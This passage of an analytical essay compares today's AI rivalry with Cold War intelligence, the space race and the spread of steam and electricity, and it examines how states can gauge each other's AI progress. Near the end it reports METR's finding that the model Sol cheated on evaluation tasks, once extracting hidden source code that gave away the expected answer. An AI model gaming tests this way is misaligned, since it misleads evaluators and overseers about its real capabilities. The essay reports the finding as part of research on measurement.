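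Gilpatric said in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986) that the speech had two purposes, one concerning the dispute with Moscow over access to Berlin and the other related to discussions with the NATO allies. Khrushchev learned from the speech that the Americans, and everyone he had been trying to impress, also knew how few missiles he had.

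In the spring of 1962 Khrushchev decided to send missiles to Cuba. One explanation is that Gilpatric's speech had left him with few other options. While people believed in the missile gap, he could get some of the benefits of a large ICBM force without paying for one. After the speech he needed missiles that could reach the United States, and the hundreds of shorter-range missiles he had could do so only from somewhere closer. The Cuban plan included launchers for about 40 of them, which would have made up for much of his shortage of ICBMs.

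The evidence for this explanation is mostly circumstantial. About seven months passed between the speech and the decision. Khrushchev said he wanted to protect Cuba, which Cuban exiles had invaded with American support in April 1961, and he resented the American missiles in Turkey. In WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Gilpatric said he regarded the deployment as a tactical step that would complicate American policy in NATO and over Berlin, not as "a major strategic move". His part in the speech gave him an obvious reason to think so. The shortage of missiles would have worried Khrushchev even if Gilpatric had said nothing, so the speech probably added to a motive Khrushchev already had.

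Better information also made an American attack look more practical. In early September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the White House aide Carl Kaysen studied whether a small surprise attack could destroy the Soviet long-range nuclear forces, and thought that it might. Kennedy did not order such an attack. The study was possible only because the Americans had begun to understand how few targets there were and where they were.

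### From Open Skies to the treaties of 1972

Eisenhower had first tried to obtain such photographs by agreement. At the Geneva summit in July 1955 he proposed "Open Skies", under which the two countries would exchange plans of their military bases and let each other's aircraft photograph them. Khrushchev dismissed this as spying. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off helps to explain his refusal. Soviet officials already knew a great deal about American bases, while the Americans would have gained a list of targets and proof of how weak Soviet forces were.

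Satellites could photograph a rival's territory without its permission. In 1962 Soviet diplomats at the United Nations proposed a ban on using satellites to gather intelligence over other countries. The proposal was awkward because Sputnik had already flown over other countries, and in the same year the Soviet Union began to recover film from its own spy satellites. It dropped the demand in 1963. The United States made acceptance easier by no longer publicising its military satellites, and it did not officially admit to photographing other countries from space until 1978. Both governments knew what was happening and avoided a public quarrel about it, as they had with the Soviet pilots in Korea.

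In *Cold War in Space*, Muszyński-Sulima (2023) argues that both countries' satellites ended the early Cold War's shortage of intelligence. They also made new treaties possible. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) led the two governments to sign two agreements on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences, and an interim agreement froze the number of missile launchers.

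Both agreements protect "national technical means", a state's own instruments, chiefly satellites, for checking a rival's compliance with a treaty. Each country promised not to interfere with the other's instruments or deliberately hide things from them. Each side gave up little security by accepting this, because the other could already photograph it. American negotiators were confident that their analysts would notice changes in missile launchers, bombers and submarines, according to the CIA's *About CORONA*. By then the satellites' cameras could show objects six to ten feet across.

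What satellites could see influenced what the treaties covered. Analysts could count missile silos from above but could not see how many warheads were inside a missile's nose, and SALT I limited launchers without limiting warheads. Both countries then put more warheads on each missile. (Satellite images of AI data centres have a similar weakness, since they show the building but not the work going on inside.)

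Photographs were also a poor guide to future plans. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* acknowledges that American analysts, after overestimating Soviet forces in the 1950s, tended to underestimate them in the 1960s. It attributes this to their failure to recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments. In September 1961 the analysts had warned that Soviet leaders themselves might not have decided how many ICBM launchers they wanted, in which case photographs could not have revealed the number. By October 1972 the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,527.

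### Do reconnaissance satellites prevent attacks?

The Cold War is only one rivalry, and both countries in it had nuclear weapons. To look for a more general effect, the political scientists Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke collected data on which countries had reconnaissance satellites and compared it with records of military disputes between states from 1950 to 2010. Countries with satellites were less likely to suffer a large attack by another state. Early and Gartzke say in a summary for the Lowy Institute that the result held after they allowed for power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

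Their explanation is that satellites make surprise difficult. An army must gather troops, vehicles and fuel for a large invasion where a camera can see them, and the attacker knows this. A country that can watch for such preparations also has less reason to strike first out of fear. Unlike most spying, satellites still work when the target knows about them, because an army is hard to hide from above.

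Early and Gartzke accept that satellites also help an attacker, but argue that an advantage everyone can see is more likely to lead to concessions than to war. This fits Fearon's model, except where a commitment problem gives one side a motive for preventive war.

We can't be sure the satellites caused the difference. For most of the period only a few countries had them, and several of those also had nuclear weapons, which alone could discourage attacks. The data also include only about a decade in which other countries could buy good commercial images. Early and Gartzke found some evidence that these images also reduced the risk of attack, but they describe the test as limited.

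Ukraine was a harder test. In early 2022, as Russian troops gathered near the border, Early and Gartzke argued in Good Authority that Russia could no longer surprise Ukraine, and that an invasion large enough to win without surprise might bring losses heavy enough to make Vladimir Putin hesitate. He invaded on 24 February. One war doesn't disprove a statistical tendency, and they had warned that satellites are better for learning what a state is doing than why. Several European governments had seen evidence of the build-up and still doubted that Putin would attack. After the invasion, Gartzke and Early pointed out that Ukrainian soldiers now knew where Russia was preparing to strike, which helped them defend themselves and take the initiative.

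### The race to the Moon

The United States kept its spy satellites secret but spent much more on a space project that everyone was supposed to watch. Barnhart calls the competition a prestige race. By her definition, a state has prestige if everyone thinks that everyone thinks it has some admired quality. A secret achievement brings no prestige, although a secret weapon can still make a country safer. States in a prestige race therefore look for projects that few others can manage, that attract attention and that people without technical knowledge can understand.

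Sputnik met all of these conditions, although it was a simple device with a battery that lasted three weeks. In a 1960 survey for the US Information Agency, 59 per cent of French respondents expected the Soviet Union to lead the world in science by 1970, and only 18 per cent expected America to. The American public seems to have been calmer than its politicians. Half of those Gallup questioned in the week after the launch were not surprised that the Soviets had been first, and 61 per cent thought satellites would probably serve good purposes.

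Eisenhower thought a space race would be wasteful, but he gradually gave way. After Sputnik, he asked Congress for $1.3 billion in extra defence money and admitted that two-thirds of it was "more to stabilize public opinion" than to meet a real need. He also approved the Saturn rocket, which had no use as a missile. In December 1957 his government rushed an early American satellite launch despite scientists' warnings, and the rocket exploded two seconds after lift-off. Khrushchev then offered the United States technical help under a programme for underdeveloped countries.

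Kennedy wanted the prestige more openly. In April 1961, after Gagarin's flight and the failed invasion of Cuba, he asked his advisers for a dramatic space project that America could win, and in May he proposed landing a man on the Moon. He said he would have preferred desalting seawater if it had been as dramatic. In 1962 he told the head of NASA that he was "not that interested in space" and that everything should serve the goal of reaching the Moon before the Russians.

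US spending on space peaked at more than 4 per cent of the federal budget, and the Apollo programme cost about $25 billion in total. *Apollo and Ming Fleets* (2015) compares Apollo with the fleets that Ming China sent across the Indian Ocean in the fifteenth century, and argues that leading powers pay for such symbols partly to make their leadership seem legitimate. Defence still cost more, taking 43.3 per cent of the budget in 1965.

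Barnhart leaves open whether prestige races make war more likely by increasing mistrust, or less likely by giving rivals a relatively peaceful way to compete. In 2022 she thought AI fitted the pattern imperfectly, because non-experts found its breakthroughs hard to see and understand. A chatbot that anyone can try, such as DeepSeek's, fits it better.

Kennedy twice suggested that the two countries go to the Moon together. He raised the idea with Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961, and Khrushchev replied that disarmament would have to come first. Kennedy made the offer publicly at the United Nations on 20 September 1963, but the Soviet government gave no formal reply, and Kennedy was assassinated two months later. Congress then barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing without congressional consent. Khrushchev's son Sergei said decades later that his father had refused at first because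 cooperation would have shown the Americans how few missiles he had, and that by late 1963 he was coming round to the idea. Sergei's account relies on memory, but it fits what the Corona photographs showed.

The Soviet Union did not commit to a Moon landing until 1964, and it kept the effort secret. Its Moon rocket failed on all four test flights. American spy satellites photographed the rocket on its launch pad in December 1967, but few Americans knew about the pictures. After Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, the Soviet government maintained for twenty years that it had never been racing to the Moon.

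## How fast did each advantage arrive, and how soon did rivals catch up?

The first American satellite followed Sputnik by about four months, while the first Soviet atomic bomb followed the American one by about four years. These intervals show how quickly a rival copied a device, but not how fast the technology was improving or how long armies and industries took to use it, and a technology can be quick in one of these respects and slow in another.

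### Steam and British productivity

Steam was slow to change the British economy. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003), estimated its effect with growth accounting, which divides the growth of output per worker into parts with different causes. Steam could raise output per worker by giving each worker more engine power, or by making that power cheaper to supply. Its contribution in any year is therefore

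s × (growth of steam capital per worker) + g × (growth of productivity in supplying steam power),

where s is the share of national income that goes to the owners of steam capital, and g is steam power's share of the economy's gross output.

Crafts calculated the second part from the falling cost of power. At 1900 prices, one horsepower cost £7.90 a year to supply in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910. With about 9.66 million horsepower in use, the cheaper power saved Britain about £37.7 million in 1910, or 1.84 per cent of its output. Spread over forty years, that adds only 0.05 percentage points to annual growth.

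Steam contributed very little before 1830. Watt patented his engine in 1769, but steam did not match water as a source of power until 1830. Even then, Britain had only 160,000 steam horsepower, and steam engines made up about 1.5 per cent of its capital stock. Mill owners had good reasons to keep their water wheels, because early engines burned a lot of coal. A Newcomen engine burned 30 pounds of coal to do work that required 12.5 pounds in Watt's engine and five in the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century. High-pressure engines depended on better boilers, which became economic for textile mills only in the 1840s.

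Steam's contribution to annual growth peaked in the third quarter of the nineteenth century. In the version of the study published a year later, Crafts (2004) put the peak about a hundred years after Watt's invention. Steam never added as much as the 0.68 percentage points a year that computers, software and telecoms equipment added in the United States between 1974 and 1990.

These figures leave out spillovers, the benefits that other industries get from a technology without paying for them. Crafts thinks including spillovers would strengthen his result on timing, since most probably came after 1850, when better engines let manufacturers build larger factories closer together. He is less sure how they would affect the comparison with computers. The method also can't show how fast Britain would have grown without steam, because people would have invested in something else.

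A technology can have a military effect long before its economic effect peaks. The steamship *Nemesis* was fighting in Chinese rivers in 1841, when steam had barely begun to affect British productivity. One suitable ship in the right place was enough to affect the fighting, whereas raising productivity required thousands of mill owners to adopt steam.

### How armed forces absorb a general technology

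Ding and Dafoe argue that armed forces adopt a general-purpose technology much as an economy does, in a process they call a general-purpose military transformation. The effect is broad because the technology has many military uses, including routine ones such as calculating a budget. The technology also helps indirectly by making industry more productive, so the country can produce more weapons of every kind. The transformation is slow because the largest gains come only after other inventions, new skills and changes in organisation.

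The main evidence comes from electricity. By the First World War, armies and navies were using it for searchlights, telephones, aiming and firing guns, and intercepting enemy messages. The dreadnoughts that caused alarm in 1909 relied on electrical instruments to direct their heavy guns together. Few people had predicted these uses. Popular writers expected electric death rays, and Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than 130 devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

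Electricity's indirect effect came through factories. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power installed in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 per cent in 1919. Britain had 154 aircraft when the First World War began, and its factories were making 30,000 a year by the end. Electricity helped make this output possible, though a government at war would have expanded production anyway.

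Ding and Dafoe use the history of radio to show that military adoption was slow. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. The British fleet had wireless sets in 1900 and a patchy worldwide network by 1914, but the German air force was not fully equipped with radio until 1938. The US Navy took about fifteen years to make radio part of its normal operations, partly because captains disliked a device that let officials on land give them orders at sea.

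Ding and Dafoe contrast electricity with the submarine, a narrow technology. The US Navy introduced what many consider the first modern submarine in 1900, and by 1913 every leading navy had a substantial submarine fleet. Those thirteen years are close to the fourteen the British navy took to get from its first wireless sets to a patchy network. The contrast looks larger because Ding and Dafoe date radio from a laboratory experiment and also count services that adopted electricity late. Their table includes the electrically powered machine guns that American forces used in Vietnam. The evidence that electricity had broad effects is stronger than the evidence that each use took unusually long to spread.

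Other scholars expect general-purpose technologies to reduce differences in military power. Daniel Drezner and Michael Horowitz, whom Ding and Dafoe cite, reason that private companies develop such technologies and sell them widely, so countries that start behind can catch up quickly. Ding and Dafoe reply that a country can buy a dynamo without being able to electrify its army. Russia was the first country to jam enemy radio in battle, in 1904, but it struggled to make full use of the technology because its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Both sides may be right, since Drezner and Horowitz are describing how fast devices spread, while Ding and Dafoe are describing how fast armed forces learn to depend on them.

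### Measuring a jump in years

Some technologies improve so suddenly that ordinary growth rates describe them badly. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for such cases in 37 historical trends and published its findings in 2020 as *Discontinuous progress in history*. It measured each jump by how long earlier progress would have taken to produce it:

size of jump in years = (new record − level expected from the trend) ÷ (average yearly progress before the jump).

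If the record for the tallest building has been rising by two metres a year, a new building 60 metres above the trend represents 30 years of progress at the previous rate. When the trend is exponential, the calculation uses logarithms, so the jump is measured in doublings instead of metres.

AI Impacts found ten events that each clearly equaled more than a century of earlier progress. The first atomic bombs were the most extreme military case, increasing the energy released per pound of explosive by an amount equal to about 7,000 years of earlier progress. The first intercontinental missile advanced the speed at which a weapon could cross the Atlantic by about 500 years. The *Great Eastern*, a British iron steamship launched in 1858, advanced ship size by about 400 years relative to the earlier trend in Royal Navy warships.

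The size of the *Great Eastern*'s jump depends heavily on how the trend is drawn. Warships had been growing at an increasing rate, and treating that acceleration as part of the trend shrinks the jump from about 400 years to little more than ten. The ship was also a commercial failure, and nobody built a larger one for about forty years. AI Impacts included many trends because someone had suggested they might contain a jump, so ten in 37 is weak evidence of how common jumps are.

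A jump on one measure may also be much smaller on another. AI Impacts found no clear sign that the first atomic bombs released more energy per dollar than ordinary explosives. What one bomb could do jumped by the equivalent of thousands of years of earlier progress, but the American stockpile stayed small for several years. The bombs therefore became a large force only gradually, which gave a rival time to respond.

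### How long rivals took

| First | Rival's answer | Time between | What the rival already had |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gloire* (France), launched November 1859 | *Warrior* (Britain), launched December 1860 | 13 months | Yards that could build large iron ships |
| First American atomic test, July 1945 | First Soviet atomic test, August 1949 | 4 years 1 month | Good physicists and stolen designs, but little uranium and no reactors |
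| Sputnik 1 (Soviet Union), October 1957 | Explorer 1 (United States), January 1958 | Just under 4 months | A rocket that could have launched a satellite in 1956 |

The French began building the *Gloire* in 1858, and the British Admiralty ordered the *Warrior* in May 1859, six months before the French launched their ship. Britain could order an iron ship so quickly because its private companies already knew how to make one. The Thames Ironworks in London built the hull, and John Penn and Sons of Greenwich, which had made marine engines for decades, supplied the machinery. Combining these existing skills required no secrets from France.

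The Soviet Union had better intelligence about its rival than Britain had in 1859, but it took much longer to catch up. Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow a description of the plutonium bomb, but Soviet engineers still had to make the plutonium. They had to find uranium ore, refine it, build a reactor large enough to turn some of it into plutonium and then extract the plutonium chemically. Their first production reactor did not start until June 1948. Espionage saved them a year or two, but it helped most with the design, and most of the effort went into making the material. The American government also controlled almost all the necessary know-how, so the Soviet Union could not hire a company that had done it before.

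The United States answered Sputnik quickly because the army's engineers had already done most of the work. They had held back in 1956 on Eisenhower's orders, and mainly needed permission and a satellite. But the American satellite, Explorer 1, weighed about 31 pounds compared with Sputnik's 184, and the rocket that launched it could not have carried a nuclear warhead to Moscow. The American missile comparable to the Soviet R-7 was the Atlas, which first flew its full range in November 1958, about fifteen months after the R-7 did. The United States therefore took four months to catch up if measured by launching a satellite, or about fifteen if measured by flying a comparable missile.

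In all three cases, the time a rival took to catch up depended mainly on what it had already built, and less on what it could learn about the leader. The rivals also had strong industries or the power to build them at almost any cost. China, by contrast, had neither when the *Nemesis* arrived, and did not launch its first sizeable steamship until 1868.

### AI models and their copies

AI's capabilities are improving much faster than steam engines did. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, rates each model by the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. GPT-4, released in March 2023, managed tasks of about three and a half minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, managed about twelve hours. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared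 with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Later estimates put the recent doubling time at about four months. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, because its current tasks are too short to test such models well.

The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index, and found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. Both organisations find an acceleration, though scholars dispute what such tests show about useful work.

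This acceleration is not a jump of the kind AI Impacts looked for. If the doubling time falls from 196 days to 89, each year brings as much progress as 2.2 years did at the old rate. Two years at the new rate therefore equal a little over four at the old one, which is far from a century. Governments may still struggle to keep up, since steady doubling every few months can take a model from minutes to days of work.

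Copying is fast too. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best models of any kind. The United States took about as long to launch its own satellite after Sputnik. As in 1958, much of the work has already been done, because researchers publish many of their methods and change employers, and companies can train one model on the outputs of another. Others can also use an open-weight model instead of building their own.

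China and the United States seem to be somewhat further apart. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. In late September, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its index. The Chinese company Xiaomi said its new model scored 46.3, ahead of other leading open-weight models. The difference in scores doesn't translate directly into months, and companies can tune their models to do well on known tests.

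Both estimates of the lag probably understate the leaders' advantage in one respect, because they compare models that outsiders can test, while the leading companies often use newer ones internally before releasing them. A country that has caught up in model quality may also still have fewer chips to run its models. Running millions of copies of a model at once requires data centres and electricity as well as the downloaded file, just as the Soviet Union needed plutonium as well as the drawings to build a bomb.

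### Firms and armed forces

Companies have adopted AI more slowly than it has improved. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to US Census Bureau surveys cited in an August 2026 article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37 per cent. Adoption has been very quick compared with that of steam, but the modest effect on profits fits the early years of the electric motor, when factories had bought motors without rebuilding around them.

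The US Defense Department began Project Maven as early as April 2017 to apply AI to military targeting and logistics. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, the reporter Katrina Manson says that every American combatant command now uses the project's Maven Smart System and that the system has supported operations against Iran. The department's annual request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

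Going from a new programme to use in every command in nine years is faster than the fifteen years the US Navy took with radio. But a command can use one system for targeting without changing how it trains officers, buys equipment or plans a campaign. On Ding and Dafoe's account, most of the benefit would come from those changes.

Slow adoption does not by itself reduce a leader's advantage. Suppose one country is four months ahead in AI models and both countries take ten years to build a new model's abilities into their armed forces. The leader's forces will still get those abilities four months before its rival's. But if the leader takes fifteen years and its rival takes ten, the rival's forces will get them more than four and a half years earlier, even though its models were always worse. When adoption is slow, differences in how well countries adopt AI can easily matter more than the lead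 in models, which governments watch closely.

This reasoning is weaker for uses that need little adoption. If a model is very good at finding software flaws, a small team could use it in a cyberattack within days of its completion, without retraining an army. A company could also quickly use its own model to speed up AI research, because it is already organised to do so. In such cases a four-month lead might matter a great deal, as a single steamer did in China. AI could also speed up its own adoption, for example by writing the software that connects it to older systems, though the profit figures do not yet show this happening widely.

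### Private companies and the Manhattan Project

The bomb was a government project from the start, while private companies lead the development of AI. Several writers think this difference alone makes the comparison misleading. A commentary in Mint called the two "polar opposites" for this reason, and Poneman similarly argued in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024) that governments had already missed the chance to monopolise AI. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. The think tank CNAS (2025) found that expertise in advanced AI remained concentrated in a handful of companies and that the US government was trying to catch up.

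The historian Adam Tooze makes the objection most forcefully in *Against historic normalization* (2026). He thinks comparing AI to the bomb flatters the present, because it evokes "ascetic bombmakers wrestling with their souls" when the money for AI comes from people hoping to become very rich. He also repeats a colleague's observation that stopping the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. In the Financial Times column itself, Tooze accepts that private contractors received much of the roughly $5.5 trillion the United States spent on nuclear arms between 1940 and 1996. But the government decided what to build and paid for it. He considers it unprecedented for a threat with such deep geopolitical effects as AI to have come from the private sector, out of the search engine and advertising business.

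Gibbons compares the American president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons with the power of the heads of a few AI companies to release models that could eventually help other people do great harm. She finds this comparison useful because it shows how much depends on single individuals. But unlike the president, the heads of AI companies are not elected public officials, and their models, unlike nuclear weapons, can be released for the public to use and improve.

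Tooze is right about the Manhattan Project, but private ownership was common in the age of steam. Watt produced his engines in partnership with the manufacturer Matthew Boulton, and a private yard, Laird's of Birkenhead, built the *Nemesis*. Charles Parsons patented his steam turbine in 1884 and drew the navy's attention to it in 1897 by racing his own small ship past the fleet at a royal review. Nine years later the *Dreadnought* had his turbines. The forum post *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* makes much the same point about electricity, which armed forces came to depend on without ever taking charge of its development.

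Risky finance is not new either. By 1855 the capital in Britain's railways was worth 30 per cent of the country's annual output, by Crafts's figures. Most of it came from private investors, many of whom had lost money when a speculative boom collapsed in the late 1840s. A British government that wanted to stop building railways would have faced some of the pressures Tooze describes. But his larger worry is about a threat to civilisation in private hands, and nobody in the 1840s seriously thought a railway company posed one.

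Rivals can catch up faster when private companies own a technology, because companies usually want more than one customer. Parsons licensed his turbine abroad, and the first large German warship with turbines, the battlecruiser *Von der Tann*, used his design. Vickers built Japan's flagship at Tsushima, the *Mikasa*, in northern England. Nobody could buy a plutonium reactor like this in 1946. AI companies are more like the shipbuilders, since they sell access to their models around the world, and some give the models away.

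Governments can limit such sales when they choose to. In 1862 Laird's built the *Alabama* for the Confederate side in the American Civil War, and the ship sank or captured more than sixty merchant ships. When the same firm built two ironclads for the Confederates, the British government seized them in 1863 and later bought them for its own navy. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) gives a general reason for governments to step in. It argues that a technology deserves a government's special attention when it is important, when companies or military branches left to themselves would neglect some of its benefits or risks, and when those effects matter for competition with other countries. Nuclear weapons can score low on the second test despite their importance, because governments already control them. AI may need more deliberate attention because private companies own it.

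An AI company can try to tell a military how to use its products, which shipbuilders were rarely in a position to do. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Entered Its Manhattan Project Era*, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 that barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that all such contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the defence supply chain. Less than five hours later the Pentagon had a replacement in OpenAI, which announced an agreement that it said contained the same two restrictions.

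## Can rival states see each other's progress in AI?

The estimate that Chinese AI models trail American ones by about seven months covers only models that outsiders can test. A government would want to know more: how much computing power its rival has, what algorithms the rival uses to train and run its models, what the best models can do, and how the rival uses them. Computing power is the easiest to observe because it requires land and electricity. An algorithm may fit on a few pages, so a rival usually learns of it from a publication, a former employee or a spy. Someone has to run a model to find out what it can do. The evidence of how a state uses its models is mainly in contracts and budgets, or in the results.

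### Counting chips from orbit

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data centre needs a great deal of cooling equipment, and most of it stands outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the institute uses this equipment to work out how much computing a site can hold. Its researchers search satellite images for cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and factories lack. They count the cooling units and the fans on each, and estimate from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products how much heat one unit can remove. The power available to the computers is

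capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead,

where the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, which almost exactly matched a permit.

The researchers use a site's power to estimate how many chips it can run. They often multiply a chip's rated power by 1.74 to allow for the rest of the server and the network, so a site with 174 megawatts for its computers could run about 100,000 chips rated at one kilowatt each. They usually have to infer the type of chip from the owner's recent purchases. They then convert the total into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's performance.

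Power estimates based on the cooling specifications alone could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Where the researchers had other figures for comparison, their model's estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of them, but this somewhat overstates the model's accuracy because they had adjusted it to fit the same figures. They think 80 per cent of their power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they first mistook one kind of cooling for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

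The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a data centre in Inner Mongolia from the first land clearing in October 2023. In March 2026 one new building had its cooling towers, but no water vapour rose from them and a crane still stood over the roof, so the researchers concluded that it was not yet running at full capacity. By May there were cars outside, and some of the fans had coloured smears, which appear when a fan is spinning because a satellite camera records each colour at a slightly different moment. By August the researchers estimated the whole site at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, that is 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

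Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a rival who checks the images regularly should have months of warning. But the institute estimates that its database covers only 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the listed sites are in the United States, where local governments often put building and air-quality permits online. China can read these permits too, much as Soviet officials once learned about bomber bases from American newspapers. A state could try to hide its capacity by spreading it over many small sites or by copying Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside and can hold tens of thousands of chips. Using such buildings will become harder as chips draw more power.

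### Missing chips

Sales and customs records offer another way to count chips, but smugglers avoid or falsify them. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers nevertheless brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for almost 300,000. Most of the uncertainty is about what share of smuggling comes to light, which might be as high as 80 per cent or as low as 10. If every allegation were true, the known cases would imply a total of 375,000 at 80 per cent and three million at 10 per cent. Evidence from the resale market inside China narrows the range.

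That interval is wider than the fourfold disagreement among American agencies in 1960 over Soviet missiles, although smuggled chips are only part of China's stock. Quartz reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and that a senior Commerce Department official, Jeffrey Kessler, contradicted him. Smuggling can still show up in trade statistics. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

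Two estimates of China's total compute agree closely. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and access to Western cloud services, and reaches about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other estimate, based on the work Chinese companies need their chips to do, is 2.8 million. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second estimate came out a day after the first and its author admitted to much more guesswork.

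An exact count of chips would still not show who was using them or for what. The same building can be used to train a new model, answer customers' questions or help design a weapon. Companies often keep their rental agreements secret, and Chinese customers can rent chips outside China. ChinaTalk argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power unless it requires identity checks like those banks run on their customers.

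### The surprise at DeepSeek

DeepSeek's computing power was not much of a secret when its R1 model caused alarm in January 2025. Its parent, the investment fund High-Flyer, had spent roughly $180 million on two data centres, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. At the time, only four other Chinese companies, all big technology firms, had as many AI chips. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, talked about the purchases in interviews in 2023. A few weeks before the alarm, DeepSeek had also released V3, the model from which it built R1, with a detailed technical report.

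Specialists therefore had good reason to expect something like R1. The information was public, but few people paid attention until they could try a free chatbot. The Soviet missile announcement of August 1957 was also public and drew little attention at first.

Outsiders could not have predicted how much DeepSeek would get out of its chips from their number alone. An analyst who assumed that a Chinese company needed as much computing power as an American one would have made the same mistake as the CIA analysts who based their forecast of the Soviet bomb on the American timetable. DeepSeek also chose to publish R1. If it had kept the model for itself or given it only to the Chinese government, outsiders might have known about the chips but nothing about the model.

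### Measuring what a model can do

Even people with full access to a model can struggle to tell how capable it is. In ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, a model plays unfamiliar turn-based games and has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. On 3 September 2026, the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard harness a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between steps and compress long conversations. With these features Astra scored 96.7 per cent even when the testers set its reasoning effort to "none", and the runs cost less. Both scores are valid,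 since the standard harness compares models from different companies on equal terms and the other shows what Astra can do with its developer's tools.

OpenAI staff wrote in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that they had been "puzzled" by the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A rival that stole a model and ran it with simpler software could easily underestimate it. Press reports can instead exaggerate progress. Many compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made the same comparison in its launch coverage.

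In June 2026 METR got an even wider range of results when it estimated the length of task, measured in human working time, that Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate depended on how METR treated attempts in which Sol cheated (METR, 2026). Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

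| Treatment of cheating | Estimated length of task | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

A full-time worker would need more than five years to work 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Part of the problem is that only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or longer, as The Decoder reported. METR judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

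These difficulties complicate Fearon's account of private information, which assumes that a government knows its own strength and only its rival must guess. If neither side knows what the leader's models can do, the leader can't reassure its rival even if it wants to. Two governments that are equally unsure may still agree on the odds, so shared uncertainty needn't cause a war. The danger of war is greater if each government relies on the test results that suit it.

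### Is there an equivalent of the bomb debris?

An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that there would be no way to detect a superintelligence comparable to the paper filters that revealed the Soviet atomic test in 1949 by catching its debris. It predicts that neither side would have intelligence good enough to tell when the other had reached superintelligence, or when AI had begun to improve itself in a continuing loop. Governments might recognise superintelligence only gradually, especially if it didn't match their idea of intelligence.

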